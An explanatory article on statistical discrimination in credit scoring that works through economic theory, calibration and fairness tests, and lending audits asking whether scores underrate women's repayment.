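# Statistical discrimination and credit scores: why a learned model can rate women below their repayment record, and which fairness constraints correct it

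## What is statistical discrimination, and what does a credit score measure?

Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that arises when a decision-maker has imperfect information about individuals and relies on beliefs about the groups they belong to. Economists developed the idea in the early 1970s, mainly to explain why employers paid Black and white workers, or women and men, differently. It also applies outside the labour market. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) include college admission officers, health care providers and police among the decision-makers who face the same problem.

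A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates the chance from records of past loans. This estimate is a credit score, and it can be wrong for a whole group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online platform and concluded that the platform's model overestimated women's default risk. To judge whether statistical discrimination explains such an error, we first need to know what a score measures and what evidence would show that it is wrong.

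### From past loans to a score

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual way to build a credit score. A model builder draws a sample of past accounts and labels each one a "good" if it is in good standing or a "bad" if it defaulted. The builder also collects what a lender could have known beforehand from the application or the borrower's credit record. Bads are scarce, and a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 of them, so builders often oversample troubled accounts. They then turn the records into hundreds of candidate variables, such as the age of a person's oldest account. A statistical procedure selects the best predictors and gives each a weight. Applying the weights to a new application produces the score.

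The builder of a score also has to decide what counts as a bad. According to the Federal Reserve, builders typically check whether any of a person's accounts ran into serious trouble within a window of 18 to 24 months, ignoring how often it happened. VantageScore 4.0, a widely used American score, runs from 300 to 850 points and predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on any account within two years, including accounts that aren't loans. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. They found that the most common serious delinquencies among young adults were unpaid phone, television and utility bills that had been sent to debt collectors. Medical bills came next, and credit cards, car loans and mortgages made up a much smaller share. A bureau's general-purpose score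 therefore predicts whether a person will pay their bills, while a lender that builds its own model can have it predict repayment of its own loans.

For a lending decision, a credit score is a model's estimate, expressed in points, of the probability that an applicant will repay. A group's repayment record, by contrast, is the share of its borrowers who repaid, so it gives no direct information about applicants whom lenders refused.

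### From a score to a loan

The simplest way to use a score is to set a cutoff, the lowest score at which the lender approves a loan. Suppose a lender borrows money at 5% a year and lends $1,000 to each of 100 people for a year at 20% interest. Borrowers who default pay nothing back. At the end of the year the lender owes $105,000 and receives $1,200 from each borrower who repays, so it breaks even if 87.5% of the borrowers repay. A lender that cares only about profit sets its cutoff at a repayment probability of 87.5%, because it expects to lose money on anyone below that. In general, the lender breaks even when *p*(1 + *r*) = 1 + *c*, where *p* is the probability of repayment, *r* is the interest rate on the loan and *c* is the rate at which the lender borrows.

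The same equation gives the interest rate at which the lender breaks even, which is 25% for applicants with a score of 84%. Suppose the model gives that score to a group of women, 87.5% of whom would repay at either 20% or 25% interest. A lender that charges everyone 20% turns these women away. A lender that prices each loan by its risk approves them at 25%, and each pays $50 more on her $1,000 loan than the group's risk warrants. Besides approving and pricing loans, lenders set credit limits to cap what they can lose on one borrower, so an applicant with an underestimated score may also get a smaller line of credit.

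Pricing by risk became common in the United States only after the late 1970s. Until then, state usury laws capped credit card rates. According to the Federal Reserve, once courts and legislatures loosened the caps, lenders began to offer credit to riskier people who had previously gone without. As a result, an error in a score can now make a borrower's loan more expensive, and checking approval rates will not detect it.

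Actual lenders want to do more than break even. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied automates both approval and pricing. It estimates the share of the principal it will lose on each borrower. For each period, it multiplies the probability of default by the balance still owed, less what it expects to recover. It then adds up these amounts and divides the total by the original loan. The higher this expected loss, the higher the return the platform targets. A borrower whose risk is overestimated therefore pays for losses that will not occur, plus a premium for seeming risky.

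### Dislike and belief

Economists distinguish statistical discrimination from taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957. A taste-based discriminator dislikes a group and will give up profit to avoid dealing with it, as when a loan officer refuses women he expects to repay. Becker's theory implies that competition should drive such lenders out, since unprejudiced rivals will pick up the profitable customers they refuse. Morse and Pence (2020), in *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, doubt that this always happens, because prejudice can survive where competition is weak or the forgone profit is small, especially where staff have discretion.

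Statistical discrimination occurs when a lender lacks information about an applicant's credit risk and uses the average risk of a group as a proxy, even if the lender has no dislike of the group. If the average is right, this raises profit, so competition does not remove it. It may still be illegal. Morse and Pence point out that lenders are barred from using the averages of legally protected groups but can get a similar effect from other variables that correlate with group membership.

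The beliefs behind statistical discrimination can be accurate, mistaken, or self-fulfilling. The two founding papers describe accurate and self-fulfilling beliefs. Edmund Phelps proposed in 1972 that an employer who sees only a noisy indicator of a worker's ability, such as a test result, will also consider the average ability of the worker's group. The employer will then treat two people with the same result differently if their groups differ in average ability, or if the test measures ability less reliably in one group. Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1973 that groups can start out identical and still end up unequal. If employers expect little of one group, its members gain less from acquiring skills, so fewer of them do, and the low expectation becomes correct.

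Fang and Moro stress that Phelps and Arrow, though often cited together, attribute inequality between groups to different sources. In Phelps's theory the groups differ before anyone makes a decision, whereas in Arrow's the decisions create the difference. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) therefore classes Arrow's case as an inefficient coordination failure.

In both theories the employer ends up with correct beliefs. A newer literature, which Onuchic also surveys, drops that assumption and studies evaluators who are wrong about a group's abilities or about how biased earlier evaluators were. Earlier economists resisted this step. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, argued that an employer who persistently misjudges a group loses money to rivals who judge it better. They found mistakes an even less convincing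 explanation than prejudice, because a prejudiced employer gets some satisfaction in return for the lost money.

They allowed one exception in a footnote: a mistake can survive if all current and potential employers make it. That exception looks narrow for employers in 1977, but it is wider for consumer credit, where three national agencies supply most of the records and many lenders buy the same scores. If the shared data or scores contain a mistake, competition among the lenders who use them does not correct it.

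According to the same footnote, it is hard to infer motives from outcomes, because a mistaken belief about a group's productivity and a dislike of the group create the same gap between what its members are worth to an employer and how the employer treats them. A bank that wrongly believes women are riskier borrowers and a bank that dislikes lending to women will both turn away women who would have repaid. With an automated lender, an auditor can in principle distinguish the two causes by examining the score and the cutoff separately.

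### Calibration and three criteria of fairness

A score is calibrated if it matches outcomes, so that 90% of applicants with a score of 90% repay. A score can be calibrated overall but not for women and men separately. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all have a score of 90%, and 94 of the women and 86 of the men repay. In total, 180 of the 200 repay, which is 90%, so a lender that checks only the total will see no problem. Comparing the default rates of women and men who have the same score is a calibration test that would reveal the difference.

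Three other criteria concern who gets approved. Take 100 women of whom 90 would repay, and 100 men of whom 80 would.

- **Demographic parity** requires the lender to approve women and men at the same rate, for instance 70 of each.
- **Equal opportunity** requires the same approval rate among those who would repay. At a rate of 80%, the lender approves 72 of the 90 creditworthy women and 64 of the 80 creditworthy men.
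- **Equalized odds** adds the same requirement for those who would default. At a rate of 30%, the lender approves 3 of the 10 women and 6 of the 20 men in that position.

A lender that satisfies equalized odds in this example approves 75 women and 70 men, so it violates demographic parity. Both equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody observes.

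An earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* states outright that different definitions of bias in credit scores give results in opposite directions. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black individuals fell seriously behind on a payment within the next four years, compared with 47% of white individuals. By the standard of calibration, the scores therefore understate Black borrowers' risk. The researchers also compared people with the same later repayment and found that they had not received the same scores. Of these two tests, only calibration checks whether a given score means the same thing for everyone who has it.

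### Three claims about women's repayment

Discussions of gender and credit tend to run together three statements:

- Women borrowers default less than men.
- Women default less than men who have the same score.
- Women at the cutoff default less than men at the cutoff.

Women borrowers can default less often than men overall even when the credit score is accurate for both. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 87.5%. All the approved women score 96%, all the approved men score 90%, and every score is exact. Women then default at 4% and men at 10%, although the lender has judged both groups correctly and applied the same cutoff. Coots and colleagues call this the problem of inframarginality. An average over all borrowers mixes those who barely qualified with those who qualified easily, and the mix can differ between groups. Comparing average default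 rates can also miss errors in the score. If the approved women score 88% and the approved men 90%, and 90% of each group repay, the default rates match even though the score is two points too low for women.

Comparing default rates among women and men who just qualify for a loan tests whether the lender holds them to the same standard. A lender with exact scores might require a 92% chance of repayment from women and 87.5% from men, perhaps out of dislike. Women who just qualify would then default at 8% and men at 12.5% because of the lender's decision rule. A score that underrates women can produce the same pattern with a single cutoff. Lower default among women at the cutoff therefore shows that the lender is in effect stricter with women, but not whether the cause is the score or the decision rule.

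Only comparing women and men with equal scores tests the score itself. If women and men with a score of 90% repay at different rates, 90% is wrong for at least one group, regardless of the lender's cutoff or how each group's scores are distributed. Comparing each group's repayment rate with 90% shows whether the model rates women too low, men too high, or both.

Loan terms can affect repayment, so the comparison should use women and men with similar loans. Lenders also keep their scores confidential. Coots and colleagues did not obtain the platform's risk score, so they compared default rates at the same interest rate instead, reasoning that the rate rises with the lender's estimate of risk. This substitute is reasonable but less precise, since a lender might also charge more to people it thinks will accept a higher price.

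### What counts as evidence about an individual?

A natural objection is that lenders should judge each applicant on individual evidence instead of group averages. The economist Lester Thurow made the general complaint in 1975, writing that statistical discrimination occurs whenever someone is "judged on the basis of the average characteristics of the group" rather than on his or her own. Aigner and Cain replied in their eighth footnote that this statement is meaningless until Thurow answers some questions. Is a person's age or test score an "own" characteristic, or does it also refer to a group, everyone with that age or score? Does statistical discrimination end only when the employer knows every relevant characteristic? Are the group's characteristics correctly judged on average?

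Much the same reply applies to credit. A missed payment is among the most personal facts in a credit file, but it affects the score only because other people who missed payments later defaulted more often. The model compares the applicant with past borrowers who share her recorded features, and her score is their repayment rate, or a smoothed version of it. Adding features narrows the comparison group but never reduces it to one person.

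The group that remains is still very mixed. Coots and colleagues trained a model on all the variables the platform used. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model rated the defaulter as riskier about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. The lender had already screened these borrowers, which makes them harder to tell apart. Among 100 people correctly scored as having a 90% chance of repaying, the 90 who repay cover the losses on the 10 who do not. Aigner and Cain regard this inequality between individuals within a group as inevitable when information is imperfect, and not as a sign that the group as a whole is worse off than another.

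So "individual-level evidence" can only mean facts that distinguish an applicant from others of her sex, interpreted using the experience of other borrowers. Thurow's objection still has some force against using coarse categories or traits that nobody chooses. But Aigner and Cain's question about whether averages are correct is a more useful test of whether a score is wrong, because repayment data can answer it, at least for people who received loans.

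However, scores can be correct on average for each sex and still ignore differences between individuals. If 92% of women and 88% of men repay, a lender could give every woman a score of 92% and every man a score of 88%, ignore everything else in their files, and pass the calibration test for both sexes. This would be pure statistical discrimination based on accurate beliefs. A man who had never missed a payment would have good reason to object, even though the lender's estimate for men as a group was correct.

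## Do women repay better than their credit scores predict?

Researchers have compared women and men with similar estimated risk in two American markets, online personal loans and subprime credit. Women defaulted as often as men or slightly less often. Data from a South African lender show a similar pattern. The differences are small, and the evidence comes from only a few lenders. Much of the evidence people cite on either side, such as women's lower average default rate or a regulator's clearance of the Apple Card, does not compare borrowers with equal scores.

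### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

The online platform that Coots and colleagues audited gave them unusually good access to its data, including every variable its model used to estimate risk and the monthly repayments on 79,251 unsecured three-year loans from 2019. It also supplied 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refusals and offers that applicants turned down. American law bars lenders from recording applicants' gender except on mortgage applications, so the platform estimated it from first names.

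| 2019 loans | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Average interest rate | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Average loan | $9,418 | $9,077 |
| Lender's annual return | 9.1% | 8.3% |

Women paid almost the same interest as men and defaulted less. The margins of error on the two default rates do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Women's loans were also slightly larger on average, so smaller debts do not explain the difference.

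The last row of the table comes from a test that Gary Becker proposed, which compares how profitable a lender's loans are across groups. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on every one-year loan after defaults, and defaulters pay nothing back. It charges 20% interest to a man with a score of 90%, meaning a predicted 90% chance of repayment. If the score is right, loans to men like him earn 8%, because 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08. A woman with the same score also pays 20%, but if 92% of women like her repay, loans to them earn 10.4%, because 0.92 × 1.20 = 1.104. The lender earns more from these women because their score is too low, so they are charged more than their repayment rate justifies.

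A lender with accurate scores would charge a safer borrower less and still earn 8%. A woman with a score of 96%, for instance, would pay 12.5%. The test is useful because women and men can differ in risk without producing different returns, provided the lender prices each loan correctly. Coots and colleagues measured the internal rate of return, which is the annual rate at which the repayments, discounted back to the day of the loan, equal the amount lent. They found that loans to women earned 0.8 percentage points more a year than loans to men, and that women's loans also earned more within each racial group.

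The higher return on loans to women doesn't appear to be a reward for taking more risk. The platform sets higher profit targets for riskier borrowers, but its targets were lower for women than for men, and it lost a smaller share of the money it lent to women. Since it derives the targets from its own loss estimates, its model must already have rated women as safer than men on average, but underestimated how much safer they were.

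Men's loans may earn the lender less because men shop around more and accept only good offers. Women did accept more of their offers in the later data (15.4%, compared with 13.8% for men). To remove this effect, Coots and colleagues simulated a market in which every approved applicant takes the loan they first asked for. They predicted the return on each loan from its size, its interest rate and a risk estimate that took race and gender into account. Men's loans still earned less in the simulation. This result weakens the shopping explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the simulation extrapolates from people who took loans to people who declined them.

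An auditor also cannot tell from returns alone whether the score is wrong or the lender deliberately charges more to customers who will tolerate a higher price. To find out, the auditor has to examine the score.

### Rebuilding the score

The platform withheld its score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own gender-blind model on the same variables. They used XGBoost, a common method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and tested the model on loans it had not learned from. The predicted default rate matched the actual rate for men but was slightly too high for women. Women also defaulted slightly less than men at the same interest rate, a comparison that supports the same conclusion without relying on the model.

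With race and gender added, the model's predictions matched the outcomes for both women and men. But it rated a defaulter as riskier than a repayer 66.7% of the time, up from 66.5%, a change well within the margin of error. A lender that judges its models only by how well they rank borrowers could easily miss this kind of error.

Coots and colleagues then predicted that if the platform adopted the gender-aware model, approvals would rise by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by about 0.5 points for men. The later data contain about 54,000 applications from women, so 1.5 points would mean roughly 800 more approvals. Men's average interest rate would go up by 0.3 points, while women's would stay about the same. Women's average may not fall because the newly approved women would be riskier than the women the platform accepts now, and their higher rates would offset lower rates for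 the others. The model also uses race, so not all of these changes are due to gender. American law forbids lenders to use either race or gender.

The genders were inferred, which is a weakness but probably doesn't overturn the finding. Random mistakes would shrink the measured gap by mixing some women in with the men and some men in with the women. The platform could not infer a gender for 17% of borrowers, and this group had the highest default rate, at 12.3%. Even if they were all women, the default rate for women would be 11.0%, still below the 11.8% for men.

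A model fitted to all borrowers should estimate their average risk about right. If it overestimates women's risk and gets men's right, it presumably underestimates the risk of borrowers whose names the platform could not classify by gender. Part of the error may therefore reflect who is in that group, and not only differences between women and men.

The missing score matters more because, although the reconstructed model uses the platform's variables, the platform may have used a different method or trained on different loans. Comparing women and men at equal interest rates avoids this problem but is less precise. The two checks have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly persuasive.

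Another limit is that three-year loans from 2019 ran through the pandemic, when layoffs and relief payments may have affected women and men differently. The return test also covers only people who received loans. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse some applicants from a group at random and still pass the test by pricing the rest fairly.

### Subprime borrowers

Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang of the University of Illinois looked at a different part of the American market in *Are Credit Scores Gender-Neutral?* (2025). They studied subprime borrowers, people whose weak credit records shut them out of the cheapest loans. Their university published a summary by Bennett (2025), in *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*, which gives three main results:

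- Women's scores were 6 to 8 points lower than men's after the researchers controlled for payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history and other risk variables.
- Women generally had equal or lower default rates than men with the same score.
- Scores predicted default slightly better for men than for women across most types of loan.

The gap of 6 to 8 points is weak evidence of an error. American scoring formulas do not use gender, so a woman and a man with identical credit files get identical scores. If a gap remains after researchers control for what is in the files, the researchers must have left out something the formula counts, or measured it too coarsely. That factor may be a good predictor of default.

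Comparing women and men with equal scores tests the score's calibration. "Equal or lower" is a cautious result because the score may have been accurate for both sexes in some comparisons. Still, the result is in the same direction as the fintech audit's, and it comes from different borrowers and from credit scores that the researchers could observe directly.

Liu told Bennett that scoring even 6 to 8 points lower can mean higher interest rates, lower credit limits and fewer approvals, and that these effects build up over repeated borrowing. A few points can decide the outcome for someone just below a lender's cutoff but may change nothing for someone far above it.

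### Does lower default prove a higher bar?

Outside the United States, most of the available evidence concerns average default rates. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024) is a guide for lenders published by CGAP, a financial inclusion research group based at the World Bank. Caire and Fernandez Vidal have worked with more than a hundred lenders in developing markets and found very few where men had a better record than women of repaying on time. Lee and Yang (2024) also cite research suggesting that women are better at repaying, even though they tend to get smaller loans or pay higher rates.

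Caire and Fernandez Vidal conclude from such figures that women face "a comparatively higher bar for loan approval than men." Their conclusion rests on the mistaken premise that if a lender judged both sexes equally accurately, the women and men it approved would have the same level of risk. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all have exactly accurate scores, and a lender approves anyone scoring at least 87.5%.

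| Score | Women | Men | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 50 | 20 | Approve |
| 90% | 30 | 50 | Approve |
| 80% | 20 | 30 | Refuse |

The lender approves 80 women and expects 5 of them, or 6.3%, to default. It approves 70 men and expects about 6 of them, or 8.3%, to default. The cutoff is the same for everyone and every score is accurate, so the gap in default rates is another case of inframarginality. A difference in average default rates therefore doesn't by itself show that the lender held women and men to different standards.

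Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among its borrowers, the lender must be holding it to a higher cutoff. For women, the proof assumes that their share of the applicants at each probability of repayment either keeps rising or keeps falling as that probability increases.

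The proof starts from the fact that, under this condition, one sex is safer than the other both among all applicants and among those above any given cutoff. Suppose women face the same cutoff as men, or a lower one. If women are the safer group, the lender will approve them at least as often as men. If they are the riskier group, the women it approves will repay no better than the men it approves. So when women have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, their cutoff must be higher than men's.

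In the example above, women repay better but the lender also approves them more often, so the test shows no sign of discrimination. The same is true of an illustration in the CGAP guide, in which a lender approves 73% of women and 67% of men, and 5% of the women's loans go bad compared with 10% of the men's. These numbers could result from a stricter approval standard for women, but they could equally result from the same standard for everyone and safer female applicants.

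Women can have a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than men even when the lender applies the same cutoff to both. Suppose every man has a 90% chance of repaying, while 60 of every 100 women have a 96% chance and the other 40 have a 75% chance. A cutoff of 87.5% admits all the men but only 60% of the women, and 4% of the approved women default, compared with 10% of the men. Comparing repayment rates would wrongly suggest that the lender holds women to a stricter standard, because it can separate safe borrowers from risky ones more easily among women than among men.

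*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example that is even harder to interpret. Police search 71% of drivers in one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches. In the other group, they search 64% and find contraband in 44% of searches. These figures are equally consistent with a lower threshold for searching the first group or the second.

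Gaebler and Goel found that their condition held approximately in data from lending, education and criminal justice, but they checked it for race, not gender. Liu and Liang's result about predictive power is somewhat reassuring. If scores separate good and bad risks slightly better among men, this kind of false alarm is more likely to suggest a higher bar for men than for women.

### What lenders' records show

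The CGAP guide includes loan data that are better evidence than its main inference. TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa, gave Caire and Fernandez Vidal data on 15,138 "buy now, pay later" loans that it had approved using a gender-blind score. Overall, 6.4% of women's loans and 8.1% of men's went bad. The researchers also divided the loans into five bands by score, which allows a rough calibration test.

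| Risk band | Women's bad rate | Men's bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 5 (riskiest) | 11.9% | 13.0% |

Women repaid better than men in four of the five bands. A simple average of the five gaps is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.7 points for the whole portfolio. The difference suggests that women were more often in the safer bands, so their scores already reflected part of their better repayment. The portfolio gap therefore overstates the error in the score, but most of it remains when borrowers are compared within bands. The guide gives no margins of error, and a one-point gap in any single band could easily be chance. Scores also vary within each band, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

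A simulation in the guide supports the same reading. Caire and Fernandez Vidal asked which past borrowers would have been accepted under a stricter cutoff, chosen to bring the portfolio's bad rate down to 5%. With one cutoff for everyone, the bank would have kept 78.6% of the women and 78.9% of the men, but the bad rate would have been 4.3% among the women and 6.4% among the men. If women were safer and the score fully reflected it, a single cutoff should have kept a larger share of them. Since the cutoff was the same for both sexes, the score is the likely cause of the discrepancy. This reasoning relies on Gaebler and Goel's condition, and it covers only people the bank had already approved.

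AB Bank Zambia went further and used gender in its lending. Between 2012 and 2019, 5% of its small loans to women and 7% of those to men went bad. Its first scorecard, introduced in 2019, gave women extra points worth about 5% of the maximum score. Over the next three years, the bad rate was 3.5% for both sexes, and women's share of loans rose from 57% to 60%. Caire and Fernandez Vidal take this as a sign that the points held women and men to the same standard. But average bad rates, whether equal or unequal, do not establish whether the standards were the same. The bank had also started sending many riskier clients through a separate, traditional review, which lowered the bad rate among scored loans for both sexes.

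Loan officers sometimes hold women to a higher standard than men. In an experiment in Egypt, 720 loan officers approved the same application 6.2% more often under a male name, mostly when the loan was a poor one (Jung, 2025, *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*). Such favouritism would raise men's default rate even if every credit score were accurate.

### Evidence of equal treatment, and of worse repayment

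The Apple Card is the best-known case in which investigators looked for discrimination against women and did not find it. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, in November 2019. The department was responding to complaints on Twitter that the bank gave women lower credit limits and unfairly refused them accounts, according to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). It reviewed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, as Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) reports. Disparate treatment means deliberately using gender, and disparate impact means harming women through a neutral-looking practice that creditworthiness does not justify. The department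 did criticise the card's customer service and apparent lack of transparency, according to Banking Dive.

This is good evidence that the bank did not apply a different rule to women, but much weaker evidence about the accuracy of the score. Underwriting data record what a bank knew when it made a decision, not who later repaid, and the card was only about three months old when the complaints began. Coots and colleagues note that an audit which adjusts for every variable in a gender-blind model will correctly show that gender has no separate effect on decisions, even though the model can still overestimate women's risk.

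Most other research on gender and credit also concerns lenders' decisions, and the results are mixed. *Gender Differences in Credit Card Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2025) found that among Americans who applied for a mortgage alone, men's total card limits were about $1,300 higher than women's, mainly because of a large gap at the top of the distribution. *Is There Gender Bias in Subprime Mortgages*, from FIU Business, reports that women borrowing alone paid interest rates 0.13 percentage points higher than male-female couples did, and that differences in default risk did not explain the gap.

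Two studies found no general disadvantage for women. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) grouped mortgage applicants with similar finances and compared acceptance rates within each group. The average ratio for sex was 1.094; a ratio well below 1 would have indicated a disadvantage for the protected group. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) tested 18 language models as raters of credit applicants, and 10 of them rated women significantly higher than men, though this count is not corrected for the large number of comparisons. Neither result shows whether women and men with equal ratings would default equally often, but together they are a reason not to assume that every automated system disadvantages women.

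*Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) examined credit scores more directly. It used a nationally representative sample of American credit records to test whether the variables in a score owe part of their predictive power to acting as proxies for gender, and found no evidence of disparate impact by gender. A score without such proxies can still be inaccurate for women if it lacks information that matters more for one sex than for the other.

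Women and men have almost identical average credit scores. *Women and Credit 2020*, a report by the credit bureau Experian, gives average FICO scores of 704 for women and 705 for men in mid-2019. Accurate scores should be this close if women and men repay equally well, but if women repay better, the similarity is a reason to suspect that the scores underrate them.

Not all groups of women repay better. In the Federal Reserve's *Gender-Related Differences in Credit Use and Credit Scores* (2018), the economist Geng Li compared about 3,900 single women and 3,800 single men aged 21 to 40. Among those over 30, 33.9% of the women had fallen behind on a payment, compared with 29.8% of the men, and 8.0% of the women had filed for bankruptcy, compared with 4.2% of the men. Women were still about 6 percentage points more likely to have a past delinquency after Li adjusted for age, education, race and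 income. They also had more accounts and longer credit histories, and so more opportunities to miss a payment. The sample does not distinguish people who never married from those who had divorced, and divorce may damage women's finances more than men's.

These single women also had lower scores, by about 18 points on a scale from 501 to 990. The gap shrank to 11 points with the demographic adjustments, and to a statistically insignificant 0.1 points when Li controlled for credit history instead. Liu and Liang's gap of 6 to 8 points among subprime borrowers did not vanish with controls, which may reflect the different population or less complete controls. The Federal Reserve result shows that women's lower scores matched their weaker credit records. It does not show whether those records predicted future repayment equally well for both sexes, because Li measured past delinquencies, which the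 scores already took into account.

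## When does a lender who uses accurate group averages treat women worse?

Statistical discrimination can hurt women even when the lender's beliefs about them are accurate. This happens if women repay less well than men on average, or if the lender has poorer information about women and wants only applicants who look unusually safe. Neither situation explains why, in most of the lending data, women default less often than men with the same score.

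Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compared the decision-maker to a traveller in a strange town who can dine at the hotel or look for a restaurant. If the traveller thinks the hotel is usually worse, and checking every restaurant would take too long, always eating out is a sensible rule, though it will sometimes mean missing a better meal at the hotel. Similarly, an employer who believes that women are less qualified on average may use sex in place of information that is harder to get about each applicant. Phelps did not excuse this, writing that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," and he did not claim that most discrimination is of this kind.

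### Combining a signal with an average

Phelps wrote about job tests, but the arithmetic carries over to loans. Let *q* be an applicant's quality, meaning her true chance of repaying. The lender sees only a signal *y*, such as a summary of her income and payment history, which equals her quality plus an error *u*:

*y* = *q* + *u*

The error is unrelated to quality and averages zero, so some applicants look safer than they are and others look riskier. Phelps assumed that quality and error both follow a bell curve. A chance of repaying cannot follow one exactly, because it cannot exceed 100%, but the approximation is good enough to show how the theory works.

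The reliability of the signal, γ (gamma), is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in quality:

γ = Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*u*))

Var is variance, a measure of how spread out values are. If γ is 0.6, 60% of the variance in signals comes from real differences between applicants and 40% from error.

To turn signals into estimates, the lender can fit a straight line through its past records that predicts quality from the signal. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of quality and signal divided by the variance of the signal. Because the error is unrelated to quality, that covariance is just Var(*q*), which makes the slope equal to γ. The line also passes through the group's average, μ, which is the same for signals and for quality. So if an applicant's signal is *y* − μ points above the average, the lender expects her quality to be only γ(*y* − μ) points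 above it:

expected quality = μ + γ(*y* − μ) = γ*y* + (1 − γ)μ

The applicant's own signal contributes γ*y* to the estimate, and her group's average contributes (1 − γ)μ. The weight γ ranges from 0, when the signal is worthless and everyone receives the group's average, to 1, when the signal is perfect and the group's average has no effect. In between, the lender moves each estimate towards the average, because an unusually good signal is probably partly luck.

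Two groups can therefore receive different estimates for the same signal if their averages differ or if the signal is more reliable for one group. In Phelps's Case 1, the groups have different averages. In his Case 2, the members of one group vary more in quality, which makes a good signal from one of them easier to believe. If the error variance is 1 for everyone, but quality has a variance of 1 among men and 4 among women, reliability is 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women. Phelps added unequal error in the test only as "a further case". Fang and Moro present unequal error as his second case, and it is the version researchers have since looked for in credit files.

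### If women and men repay at different rates

Suppose reliability is 0.6 for everyone, and 90% of women and 88% of men would repay. A woman and a man both apply with a signal of 85.

- The woman's estimate is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 90 = 87.0.
- The man's estimate is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 88 = 86.2.

The lender raises both estimates because 85 is below average for both sexes, but it raises hers more. The 0.8-point gap between the estimates is the two-point difference in averages multiplied by 1 − γ. If the reliability γ were 0.9, the gap would shrink to 0.2 points. Using accurate averages therefore helps the group that repays better, and a lender with a cutoff of 87 would approve the woman and refuse the man.

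A lender who uses accurate group averages treats women worse only if women repay less well than men. Women borrowers defaulted less often than men at the American online platform, TymeBank and AB Bank Zambia. If women applicants were also safer than men, accurate averages would have raised women's scores there. Some groups of women have worse repayment records, such as the single women over 30 in Li's Federal Reserve study, and an accurate average would count against them.

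Accurate group averages also put individual men at a disadvantage. If a woman and a man each have a true 92% chance of repaying, their signals will average 92, and the lender's estimates will average 91.2% for her and 90.4% for him. Aigner and Cain described the same pattern in employment as an apparent paradox. At every level of ability, workers from the group with the lower average are paid less than their equals in the other group, yet each group as a whole is paid in line with its productivity. This happens because the employer knows that the group averages differ but cannot see that two individuals are equally able.

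Aigner and Cain concluded that unequal pay for equal signals is not economic discrimination when the averages really differ. If anything, they argued, equal pay would discriminate against the more productive group. They would look for the injustice in earlier causes, such as schooling that left one group with a lower average. In the loan example, their argument implies that a lender who gives the same score to the woman and the man with signals of 85 underrates the woman.

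### If information about women is noisier

Now suppose that creditworthiness has the same average and spread among women and men, but that the lender's signal is less reliable for women. We measure creditworthiness in standard deviations from the average and set the signal's reliability at 0.5 for women and 0.8 for men.

Since the average is 0, the lender multiplies each woman's signal by 0.5 and each man's by 0.8. A signal of +1 gives a woman an estimate of +0.5 and a man +0.8. A signal of −1 gives her −0.5 and him −0.8. The lender therefore rates a woman lower than a man when both have the same good signal, and higher when both have the same bad one.

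As a result, women's estimates cluster more closely around the average than men's. Signals in this example have a variance of 1/γ, so the estimates have a variance of γ² × 1/γ = γ. Their standard deviation is √γ, about 0.71 for women and 0.89 for men. Because the estimates follow a bell curve, we can use these figures to calculate how many applicants pass any cutoff.

| Cutoff for estimated quality | Women who pass | Men who pass |
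|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 76% | 71% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 24% | 29% |
| +1 | 8% | 13% |
| +2 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Noisier signals hurt women only where the cutoff is above the average. At a cutoff of +0.5, a woman needs a signal of at least 1.0, while a man needs only 0.625. At a cutoff of −0.5, a woman needs only −1.0, while a man needs at least −0.625.

A lender that approves most of its applicants has a cutoff below the average, and under these assumptions it would approve more women than men. But if it reserves its best interest rates for the safest tenth of applicants, women would be underrepresented in that tenth. An auditor who looked only at approvals would miss this and might conclude that the lender favours women.

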